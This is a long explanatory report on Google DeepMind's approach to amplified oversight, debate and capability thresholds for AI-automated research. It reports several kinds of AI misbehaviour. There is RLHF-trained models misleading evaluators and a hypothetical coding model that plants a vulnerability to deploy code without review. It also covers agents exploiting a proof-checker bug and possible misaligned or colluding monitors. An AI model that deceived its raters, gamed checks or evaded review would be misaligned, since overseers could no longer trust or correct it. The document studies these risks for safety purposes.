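# Google DeepMind on AI-assisted oversight and thresholds for automated AI research

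## The oversight problem and Google DeepMind's two documents

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and develops the Gemini models. Two documents contain most of its public position on how people can keep control of AI that outperforms them. The research paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes amplified oversight, in which people supervise very capable AI with the help of AI. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a company policy that lists levels of AI capability at which Google will strengthen its protections. Two of those levels concern AI that speeds up or takes over the work of building better AI.

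Both documents stem from a practical difficulty. Developers train a model by judging its output, which works only to the extent that someone can tell good work from bad.

### Training on human judgments

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. That alone does not make the model helpful or truthful, so they train it further on people's opinions of its answers. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

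OpenAI's researchers described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People first write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Then the model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A second program, the reward model, learns from the rankings to predict how a person would rate a new answer. Finally, the model answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* also lists human preference data among the model's training data.

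Shah and colleagues point out that having people rate answers is quicker and cheaper than having them write more examples, and a comparison between two answers carries information that a single example lacks. Rating also lets a model get better than its raters, since someone who could never write a good proof or a fast program may still recognise one. These advantages depend on raters being able to recognise good answers.

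### When the judge cannot tell

Suppose a model is testing a new training method. It returns four thousand lines of code and a chart on which the new method beats the old one. But the code that prepares the data lets a few hundred test questions into the training set. The system being tested has already seen some of the answers, so the chart is worthless. A reviewer with one afternoon reads the main functions, runs the code's tests, which pass, and approves the work.

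The training algorithm receives only the approval, so it makes the model more likely to produce similar work, including the leak. It may even favour the leak, because without it the experiment would probably have shown a smaller gain, or none, and a reviewer might well have rated the work lower.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe the gap with three quantities: the true quality of an output (R\*), the rating that a person with limited time gives it (R^human), and the automatic score that imitates such ratings during training (R^train). Training raises R^train, which tends to share people's blind spots, so a model can raise both its score and its human ratings while R\* stays the same.

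They then tested whether this happens in practice. For programming, they first observed that their evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. So they rewarded a small coding model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem, out of 34 on average. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs written before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code. The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs written after training, although correctness had barely improved. The share of programs they misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model had learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed the evaluators' tests. Its code had also become harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

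The programming result is somewhat less surprising than it sounds, since rewarding a model for passing two easy tests comes close to training it to do only that. Wen and colleagues reasonably reply that their stand-in for human ratings agreed with the actual ratings almost as well as the human raters agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). They also ran a question-answering experiment with a reward model trained on a large public collection of human preferences, in which the evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. The models had only 7 billion parameters and the evaluators had little time, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a 2026 model would fool an expert who had a week to check its work. The direction of the effect is still worth taking seriously. So is the smaller finding that a detector reading the model's internal activity caught deliberately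 planted flaws almost perfectly but did no better than chance on these unplanned ones.

Judges can also fail by rejecting good work. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's short summary of its paper, gives the example of Move 37, which the company's Go program AlphaGo played against a human champion. The move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, and even Go experts did not see at first how good it was. Training AlphaGo on those experts' first impressions could have taught it to avoid the move.

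By late 2026 oversight also faced a more mundane problem, the volume of AI-written work. A competent engineer could find the leak in the example in a day, but may have forty such programs waiting. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In their view, volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They propose having the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without AI help, and halting the work if they cannot.

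*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes the more modest proposal that companies keep a running record on samples of AI-made research output. They would log whether a person reviewed the work, how much AI helped with the review, how serious the defects were and how long they took to surface. Such a record would at least show whether review is falling behind.

### The April 2025 paper

Google DeepMind released its paper on 2 April 2025. It is 145 pages long, according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), and has thirty authors, including Rohin Shah, who is listed first, and the company's co-founder Shane Legg. The company defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Shah and colleagues plan for a somewhat more capable system they call Exceptional AGI, which matches or exceeds the 99th percentile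 of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They think it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work and describe their approach as a research agenda with many open problems.

The paper covers only severe harm, meaning harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". This includes the permanent destruction of humanity but not a fatal crash of a self-driving car. The authors leave society to draw the line between the two.

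They sort the routes to severe harm by who, if anyone, intends it. In misuse, a user intends the harm, as when a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, for example by giving confident answers that it "knows" are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. A mistake is harm that the system causes without knowing it, as when an AI that runs a power grid overloads a line because nobody told it the line needed repair. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. An example is the gradual transfer of political and economic responsibilities to machines.

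The paper deals with misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues set aside mistakes, because ordinary testing and safety engineering work well when there is no adversary, and structural risks, which often require new norms and institutions that one developer can hardly supply.

The distinction between misalignment and mistakes depends heavily on the word "knowingly", which has a broad technical meaning here. Harm counts as misalignment if it comes from an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor in the AI system or its training, that the designers would not endorse. The system need not be able to put the reason into words. The leaked test questions, for example, are a case of misalignment if the leak happened because past training rewarded impressive charts, but a mistake if it came from a mislabelled data file. The reviewer sees the same bug either way, so the distinction is hard to apply from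 the output alone. Mistakes in AI research are not obviously easier to deal with than misalignment. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws in research code can carry over into the models trained with it, where they may escape detection and where fixing them requires retraining.

Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding model that is rewarded according to how many of its code changes the company puts into use. It learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code, and it writes tests that are easy to pass. The developers come to trust it, give it more permissions and review it less. Eventually it submits a change with a hidden vulnerability that later lets it deploy code without review. Shah and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and say it concerns them more than any other risk. They acknowledge that the example's weakest step is the one where training produces an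 unintended goal with such a long horizon. As of April 2025 they had not observed this, and they rated it anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

Google DeepMind proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goals. Developers judge the model's outputs through amplified oversight, in which AI assistance helps people judge what they could not judge well alone. For instance, two copies of a model might argue in front of a human judge. Developers use these judgments to train the model, and they look for unusual situations in which it would still go wrong so that training can cover those too. The second line is system-level security, such as monitoring and access control, which limits the damage if the model turns out misaligned.

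Amplified oversight comes first in this plan, and the training that follows can only be as good as the judgments that oversight provides. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

The Framework is older than the paper and has a different purpose. Google published the first version in May 2024. Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, is the newest version on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page.

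Its central device is the capability threshold, which sets in advance how capable a model must be before strong protections are required. These protections cost money and slow down research, and they achieve little for a model that could not do serious damage if it tried. But when the potential harm is severe, developers can't wait for it to happen before adding them. To set a threshold, Google traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and identifies the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause such harm. Without protective measures, a model at this level, called a critical capability level, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels, which are lower and concern harm that is significant but not severe.

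Some thresholds cover misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Others cover misalignment and machine-learning research and development (building better AI). Google includes research and development because a model that is good at it could, if poorly managed, weaken society's ability to handle AI risks of every kind.

Google tests each new frontier model before its first external release, except for some small, low-risk releases. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, in case a model reaches that level between assessments. If a model reaches no threshold, Google considers the risk acceptable. If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model has reached the critical level, Google must also write a safety case,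 a structured argument that its protections have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before the model is released.

Reaching a threshold requires Google to follow a procedure and make a judgment, but does not trigger an automatic response. Google describes its assessments as partly subjective, and it can accept weaker security than the Framework recommends if it judges the existing measures adequate. Outsiders therefore have to ask how good Google's judgment is.

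Many of the protections concern model weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that hold everything the model has learned. They are stored as a file that a thief could copy. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on other computers, where Google can't monitor it, and can often remove its trained-in refusals with a little further training. Google therefore recommends a level of security for the weights at each critical level. The same measures guard against a model that tries to copy itself out of Google's systems.

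Shah and colleagues present the Framework as their misuse strategy in practice, and the Framework's footnotes refer readers to the paper for the safeguards themselves. Roughly, the Framework sets out when safeguards are needed, and the paper describes what they might be. Google's most recent large application of the thresholds is in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026).

### Three roles for AI

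Talk of "using AI to make AI safe" runs together three jobs, and success in one of them is weak evidence about the others.

One job is to help whoever is judging a particular output see what matters. In the research-code example, an AI reviewer would read all four thousand lines and point to the one where the test questions enter the training set, so the human reviewer would have only that line to check. Something like this already happens. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for going through the papers' code. One thought the AI had beaten the very good human reviewers only on that point. Another described a problem that an AI reviewer had raised from the raw code but added "if true", since the AI's help needs judging too.

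Helping a safety researcher is a different job. The researcher chooses the question and is responsible for the conclusion, while AI writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the analysis. This makes the work faster, but it also puts the researcher in the same position as the reviewer with the four thousand lines.

The most ambitious job for AI systems is to replace the researcher by picking the questions, designing the studies and interpreting the results with little human work. People would then have to evaluate a whole programme of research in a field where nobody knows the right answers, and they would probably need a good deal of AI help to do it. Shah and colleagues want to automate alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the intended goals) where that is feasible, but they treat automation as a way to speed the research up "rather than as the primary aim". They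 contrast this with OpenAI, which had made automated alignment research the focus of its approach.

In daily work, it is hard to tell whether AI is helping people or replacing them. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development. Leading meant completing most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervised, corrected and approved the work. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can do all three without understanding the work.

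An AI system that can design, run and interpret experiments on making models safe can very likely do the same for experiments on making them more capable. A company that succeeds in replacing its safety researchers with AI should therefore expect its systems to be near the Framework's thresholds for AI research.

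## Why Google DeepMind relies on AI help for safety

Shah and colleagues base their plan on several beliefs about how AI will develop. They see no reason why AI should stop improving once it matches people. They find it plausible that very capable systems will exist by 2030, and that AI that automates research will set off runaway acceleration. However fast progress becomes, they expect capabilities to grow fairly smoothly with the resources put into them. If AI becomes more capable than its supervisors, people alone can't judge its work, and if progress also speeds up a great deal, they won't have time to try. AI would then have to do much of the checking.

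The plan assumes that near-future AI will come from today's methods, learning and search, with ever more computing power and data. Training with these methods requires a signal of which outputs are good, so oversight is a large part of the plan. Samuel Albanie, who contributed mainly to the paper's section on assumptions, called this one of the paper's looser assumptions in Daniel Filan's podcast episode *45 - Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, recorded just after the paper came out. It would still hold if another design replaced the transformer, which current language models are built on, but not if AI were made by uploading human brains. Shah and colleagues say that if a new approach to building AI took over, they would have to rethink their safety approach from the ground up.

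### No ceiling at the human level

The evidence that AI can surpass people comes mostly from particular tasks. In 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, against 2882 for the best human player ever, which implies an expected win rate of 98.8%. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein shapes more accurately than the best scientists can. Shah and colleagues expect superhuman performance on more and more tasks because AI systems have become more general. They also looked for a principled argument that progress must stop at the human level and found none, though they call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal".

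A computer can score results in both chess and protein structure without relying on human judgment, which weakens the case a little. Superhuman chess therefore doesn't prove that training on human judgments can produce superhuman work in fields where those judgments are the only score available.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss a deeper objection in *From AGI to ASI*, a later report, mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, on how AI might develop after it reaches the human level. The objection is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis that one of them, Alexander Lerchner, put forward. Current models learn from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts. If a modern model were trained on just as much text, but with no science from Newton onward, it seems very unlikely that it would reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal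 gravitation. Perhaps today's models look superhuman because they are fast and remember everything, but they still rely on human concepts.

Genewein and colleagues reply that even if each system got stuck near the human level, very large numbers of them working together might still outperform human organisations. They also list recent AI results, including a proof that solutions to one version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. These results don't settle whether AI can form new basic concepts. But the barrier matters less for oversight than it first appears, because a supervisor would struggle to check a million lines of competent code even if every line used familiar ideas.

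Shah and colleagues conclude that people alone can't oversee sufficiently powerful AI systems. Supervision gets harder as the gap in ability between the AI and its human overseers widens, especially when the AI works at machine speed and scale.

### Planning for 2030

The claim about 2030 is fairly modest. Shah and colleagues say they are highly uncertain and that short timelines are plausible. They cite surveys in which AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast put a 50% chance on this happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts start from estimates of the computation in the human brain, moved her median date for AI as transformative as the industrial revolution from 2052 to 2040 within two years. Sevilla and colleagues found that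 a training run in 2030 could feasibly use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's.

None of this is strong evidence for a particular date, and the paper doesn't present it as such. An older review of 95 AI predictions found that experts' forecasts contradicted one another and looked no different from those of non-experts. Many put the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years away.

Because of this uncertainty, Shah and colleagues take what they call an "anytime" approach, in which developers should be able to put the safety measures in place quickly, whenever they turn out to need them. A method that depends on fifteen more years of theory doesn't meet this requirement, however good it might eventually be. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit into current training methods. Amplified oversight fits well because it mainly improves the judgments that training already uses. They leave out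 slower lines of work, such as agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) and formal methods, though they think these deserve investment too.

Many experts expect AGI well after 2030. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a panel of 205 experts whose median date for AGI was 2050, with 25% and 75% dates of 2039 and 2065. On those figures, the chance of AGI by 2030 is well under a quarter. That is still enough to justify preparing, since being unprepared in 2030 could do irreparable harm, while preparing two decades early would waste some effort. But if safety turns out to need deep theory, twenty years of quick measures would have been a poor use of the time. Albanie told Filan that Google DeepMind therefore keeps some diversity in its research, including work that makes little sense if progress is very fast.

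### Research that speeds itself up

AI does AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI does more research. This loop might accelerate or might peter out, depending on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Shah and colleagues take a growth model from economics to make this precise. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to A, and

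dA/dt = k · A^γ, where γ = 1 + λ − β.

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much progress additional researchers add, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as the field advances. If the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before.

If β = 1, for example, then with r = 0.83 each doubling takes about an eighth longer than the last, so progress slows. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight times the length of the first. No real system can do that, so some limit would have to stop the acceleration, but a great deal could happen first.

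The best data come from computer chess, where Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, only about one standard error below 1. In computer vision, reinforcement learning and two other fields, their median estimates were above 1, though not significantly so. The model is also crude. Leaving out the experiments that research needs makes its estimates of speed too high, and holding the number of computers fixed makes them too low. Economists disagree widely about the consequences. William Nordhaus concluded that explosive growth was probably a century or more away, while Moorhouse and MacAskill estimated a more than 50% chance that AI brings at least a century of technological progress in a decade.

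Genewein and colleagues discuss the objections at greater length. Even a very fast AI researcher has to wait for experiments to finish and chip factories to be built. Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues think automation could overcome this particular problem. If effective computing power (hardware and software gains combined) grows about tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after little more than a year, which is far less time than it would take to train that many people.

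They conclude only that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out". Self-improvement might also fizzle out quickly, and they call its dynamics poorly understood. This isn't really independent support for the 2025 paper, since Albanie, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers. But the 2025 plan only needs continued acceleration to be plausible, and some outsiders now make much stronger predictions. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

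If AI progress did accelerate, people would have very little calendar time to notice new problems and respond. Shah and colleagues conclude that work on reducing risk would also have to speed up with AI's help.

### Smooth progress at any speed

Runaway acceleration is compatible with the belief that AI progress is roughly continuous, because the paper defines continuity relative to inputs (computing power, data and research effort) and makes no claim about calendar time. If AI multiplies the amount of research tenfold, capabilities may increase sharply within weeks while still rising smoothly relative to the research done.

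Shah and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. The first is that large jumps are rare in the history of technology, especially in areas where many people are already working hard. The second is that scores on broad AI tests have been fairly predictable. One group predicted average performance on 17 tasks to within one percentage point from models that used a twentieth of the computation. Performance on individual tasks is harder to predict, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in a single jump. In the two cases they describe, training computation had grown roughly tenfold.

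Some apparent jumps also disappear when researchers use a smoother measure, such as partial credit for a nearly correct answer. The paper acknowledges that this is weaker support than it looks, because people usually care whether the model can do the task, and a smooth measure is easy to find after the jump has happened.

Continuity allows a developer to learn by trial and error, because problems with the next model should resemble problems with the current one. The developer can test for flaws and fix them without a plan for arbitrarily capable AI. Occasional surprises are tolerable if they are small enough and confined to narrow skills.

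Trial and error takes time, though. Suppose AI passes through eight capability steps, each large enough to need a new round of safety checks. A round takes eight weeks: three to run the tests, three for people to study the results and two to fix what they find. If the eight steps take two years, a new step arrives every thirteen weeks, and the team has five weeks to spare. If AI systems doing the research deliver the same eight steps in three months, the steps are no bigger and a graph of capability against research effort looks the same. But a new step arrives about every eleven days, and the team is still on its second round of checks when the eighth arrives.

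If the company made each step wait for its checks, the eight steps would take at least 64 weeks, and checking would set the pace of research. It could instead give most of the checking to AI. If people kept one week per step to weigh the evidence and decide whether to continue, AI would have about four days to do the other seven weeks of work. Nobody would have time to redo that work by hand, so people would spend much of their week deciding how much to trust it.

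Filan put much the same problem to Albanie. Albanie answered that the checks would become more frequent in calendar time, and that the company would keep estimating how far ahead it could rely on its safety measures. If the company could not be confident enough for the next stage, "the system would have to stop". Filan then asked whether AI researchers would have to do much of the safety work in such a period. Albanie said yes, calling this "a fairly foundational component" of the plan when things move quickly.

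### How much safety research AI should do

That answer seems at odds with the paper's best-known sentence on the subject. Shah and colleagues write that their approach is "not primarily targeted" at building an AI system that can do safety research, although developers can specialise it for that purpose. Someone who read only the summary might conclude that Google DeepMind wants people to keep doing most of the safety research.

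In the full section on assumptions, Shah and colleagues describe AI first assisting researchers, as "augmentation, rather than replacement", and people then handing over increasingly complex research and engineering. They believe AI will ultimately need to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety" to keep pace. They expect this handover to be a riskier time, because progress will be fast and people will have to make decisions quickly. People would also need efficient ways to verify the AI researchers' work.

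Albanie told Filan that automated safety research is "implicit in our plan if the trajectory rolls forwards in a certain way", which reconciles the two positions fairly well. For now the company spreads its effort over several approaches, but it would concentrate on automation if AI development accelerated. Rivals whose goal is an automated safety researcher would build one as early as they could, whereas Google DeepMind would build one in response to faster progress. If progress were fast, the difference would largely disappear. By the plan's logic, the company should already be moving toward automation if AI is speeding up its research.

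How well this works depends on whether AI helps safety research as much as it helps capabilities research. Shah and colleagues expect it to help both about equally in the near term, since both kinds of researcher need to write experiments and build datasets. They don't know what will happen later, and say that if AI starts to help capabilities research more, automating safety research might need more investment. There is some reason to expect this, because AI improves fastest where it can measure its own success, and much safety research has no agreed score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) deliberately chose problems with public benchmarks when they tested automated researchers on safety work in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*.

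Shah and colleagues' long-term plan relies on what they call bootstrapping, in which an aligned AI system helps align its successor. They point out that only their first line of defence, training a model to have the intended goals, makes this possible. Monitoring and access controls might stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe, but they can't make it do safety research as well as it can, and subtle sabotage of novel research would be hard to detect.

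The team's later statements have mostly sharpened this position. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still call the 2025 paper the best place to read their overall vision, but they describe their team as "fully in the midgame" and more focused on getting safety work into production. Speaking only for himself in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah said the team usually looks somewhere between three months and five years ahead (quoted in the LessWrong post *rohin shah on agi safety*) and doesn't try to foresee every distant problem. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Shah and Anca Dragan also argued for keeping AI reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for scheming and deception. Readable reasoning would give human supervisors some evidence of their own, beyond what an AI helper reports.

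### Who checks the helper?

An AI assistant could help the reviewer by reading all four thousand lines of research code, but if it reported no serious problems, it might be wrong. If it is weaker than the model that wrote the code, it may have missed the leaked test questions. If it is equally capable, it may have the same blind spots or deliberately withhold problems. A second assistant could check the first, but its work would need checking too.

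This regress isn't necessarily fatal, because the reviewer often doesn't have to take the assistant's word. If the assistant points to the leaking line, the reviewer can check that line, whatever the assistant's motives. Shah and colleagues describe the general idea as reducing a question that is too hard to supervise to easier ones that people can probably supervise. This works much less well when the assistant says nothing, because the reviewer has no claim to check. That is one reason to set two AI systems against each other and reward each for exposing the other's flaws. The approach also works badly when the true reason for an answer has no short explanation.

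Another option is bootstrapping, which would start with a system simple enough for people to check and have each generation help check the next. Errors can accumulate along the chain. If each handover had an independent 95% chance of preserving the right goals, and no failure was ever corrected, ten handovers would all succeed about 60% of the time. But alignment could also improve, because a more capable model may be better than its predecessor at finding the situations in which its successor would misbehave. Nobody yet has the data to say which effect would be stronger.

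Automatic tests don't end the regress, because they have flaws too. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Several other agents, without being told to, denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. These objectors had no way to punish the cheats or reach the experimenters. Paglieri and colleagues think that with such means the objectors could have contained the problem.

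This gives some support to both sides, since AI systems checked other AI systems without being told to, but the same population produced the cheats. The honest agents would also need protection against collusion and persuasion. Shah and colleagues accept that a safety case based on supervision has to rule out misaligned monitors. They claim only that helpers should let people oversee a system moderately more capable than they are, not that this would work for superintelligence.

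The harder problem in 2026 is probably where to start the chain. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He and Wiblin say that none of the available fixes is reliable yet. Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind's safety team in 2026, wrote that researchers "don't currently know how to make sure AIs are safe enough" for recursive self-improvement, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'*.

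Shah is more hopeful. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of the December 2025 interview, Shah expects to see problems coming and thinks researchers can already practise overseeing systems that outperform them. But Shah sees some risk that good behaviour will not continue once AI becomes powerful enough to take control. Gradual progress is little help there, because a small increase in ability could greatly change what a misaligned system can do without being stopped. Wiblin objected that success with current models is weak evidence about superhuman ones.

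### Who pays for the checks?

A critic could accept all of the technical reasoning and still doubt the plan. The critic might argue that safety at Google DeepMind depends mainly on whether its leaders will accept even moderate sacrifices, and that better plans from the safety team would make little difference. In the earlier example, waiting for human checks meant that three months of progress took more than a year, which would be a serious delay for a company in a race. Albanie's statement that work would have to stop without an adequate safety case therefore depends on executives being willing to stop it.

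Shah and colleagues do not answer this in their 2025 paper because they leave out governance, though they call it at least as important as the technical side. They do note that restraint by one developer may achieve little if a less careful rival continues.

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, took up that point in July 2026. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, he called for a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, and for laboratories to coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. This is some evidence that the leadership would accept delay, but a delay that binds every competitor would hurt Google much less than one it imposes on itself. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, the blogger thezvi quotes a further complaint from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that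 the proposal has no plan for what to do once a model proves dangerous.

The same post covers the resignation of Alex Turner, a core contributor to the 2025 paper. By his own account, Turner tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything the government wanted, including autonomous weapons. The dispute was about military use, not amplified oversight, but the company still went ahead with something a safety researcher had asked it to turn down.

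## What amplified oversight is and how debate is meant to provide it

Shah and colleagues want amplified oversight to make a person's feedback on an output of a superhuman AI system as good as it would be if that person understood all of the system's reasons for producing the output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision. AI assistance has to bring the feedback as close to this standard as it can. Nobody can directly measure how far the feedback falls short, because no such ideal judge exists for comparison.

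### Why the reasons matter

Suppose two models submit identical reports that a new training method beats the old one. The first model chose its test because researchers commonly use it. The second chose the same test because past training had taught it to favour tests whose questions have leaked into the training data, which makes scores look good. A judge who sees only the reports has to rate them equally, and training then reinforces whatever produced each report. A judge who knew the reasons would rate the second report lower. These reasons count even if the model could not put them into words, as in the paper's definition of misalignment.

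Shah and colleagues start from a more ambitious principle, informed oversight. If people knew everything an AI system knew when it produced its outputs, and always judged correctly whether to endorse them, they could rule out misalignment. Amplified oversight tries to achieve this for one output at a time, which leaves some problems unsolved. A model can receive perfect feedback on every training example and still learn an unintended goal that fits all of them. Developers need other methods to prevent this, such as training on unusual situations. Amplified oversight also can't reveal what the AI system doesn't know, such as that a chemical compound it designed is dangerous.

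In ordinary human feedback, judges have only the output and what they can work out in the time available. An AI model can do the rating quickly and cheaply instead, but without help it may miss the same flaws as a person, and others too. Shah and colleagues still expect to use AI judges widely, because expensive oversight can't cover every case. They want these judges to request guidance when they are unsure. Amplified oversight would supply that guidance, so it has to reach a verdict even on hard cases.

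Monitoring, by contrast, checks a system already in use for dangerous actions, which the company can then block or investigate. It should catch what training missed, so Shah and colleagues would ideally use different techniques for monitoring than for training.

### From critique to debate

The simplest form of amplified oversight is critique, in which a model points out possible mistakes and a person checks them. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a long time to verify all of it, but they could quickly judge a few lines that an AI critic had singled out. However, the critic may be wrong, and a person may defer to it if its explanation is persuasive.

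Other methods break a hard task into easier ones. In iterated amplification, a person combines answers to easier subquestions into an answer to a harder question, gradually building a training signal for difficult problems. In recursive reward modelling, developers use human feedback to train helper models on simple tasks, then use the helpers to judge work on harder tasks. Both methods depend on finding subtasks that are easier than the original question and together settle it.

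Debate extends critique by letting each side attack the other's criticisms. In 2025, Google DeepMind planned to focus most of its amplified oversight work on debate, partly because researchers can study its theory before superhuman AI exists. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. Two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, and may be instructed to choose the debater "who said the most useful true thing". Each debater is rewarded only for winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

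Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether the claim holds in a given setting.

### A debate about leaked test questions

In the earlier example, four thousand lines of research code produced an impressive but worthless chart. In a debate about that code, one copy of the model, the defender, submits it and answers that the new training method is better. The other copy, the challenger, answers that the experiment doesn't show this.

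The challenger first claims that some of the test questions are also in the training data. The defender replies that the code removes duplicates, and quotes the line that does so. The line is in the code, and a judge who stopped here would side with the defender. But the challenger answers that this line removes only exact matches, and quotes a test question that appears in the training file with an extra space. The judge searches the file and finds the question.

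The defender reasonably replies that if both methods were trained on the same file, the leak helped both and the comparison may still be fair. The challenger then points to the log of the old method's run, which lists an earlier data file. The judge opens that file, sees that the test question isn't in it, and declares the challenger the winner. The judge has checked a few facts and has not had to read the code.

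The judge's opinion changed several times, so the debate shouldn't end as soon as the judge feels sure. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Bali sounds better than Alaska until one debater mentions that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bali sounds better again once the other points out the expedited passport service. In their design, a debate continues until one side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

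The holiday debate also leaves out most of what a travel guide would cover, such as beaches and the weather in February. The possible arguments and replies form a huge tree, and the judge sees only one path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters chose their strongest moves.

### How a verdict trains the model

In the code debate, the challenger might score 1 and the defender −1. The training algorithm then makes the defender's choices, including the decision to submit that code, less likely. Because both debaters are copies of one model, debate trains it both to find flaws and to produce work that withstands scrutiny. A defender facing a competent challenger should score higher if it removes the leak before submitting the code.

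People can't judge millions of debates, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model on a sample of human verdicts and using it to judge most of the rest. The reward model could be weaker than the debaters, as long as judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers could measure its errors by having people judge some of the same debates. Shah and colleagues would also like each judgment to provide more information. A bare preference between two answers provides at most about one bit, whereas written criticism or a rating for each step can show what the model did wrong.

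According to Irving and colleagues, a trained model can answer without a debate because it has learned to give answers that would hold up in one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) suggests continuing to run the debate after training, without a human judge, and trusting the first model's output unless the second points out a flaw. This takes more computing power but offers some protection when a request differs from anything in training.

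### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues studied the limits of debate by replacing the human judge with a simple computer program, H, whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. Without help, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI system supplies an answer with evidence, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. With one argument x from the defender and one reply y from the challenger, the defender can win on question q if

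there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

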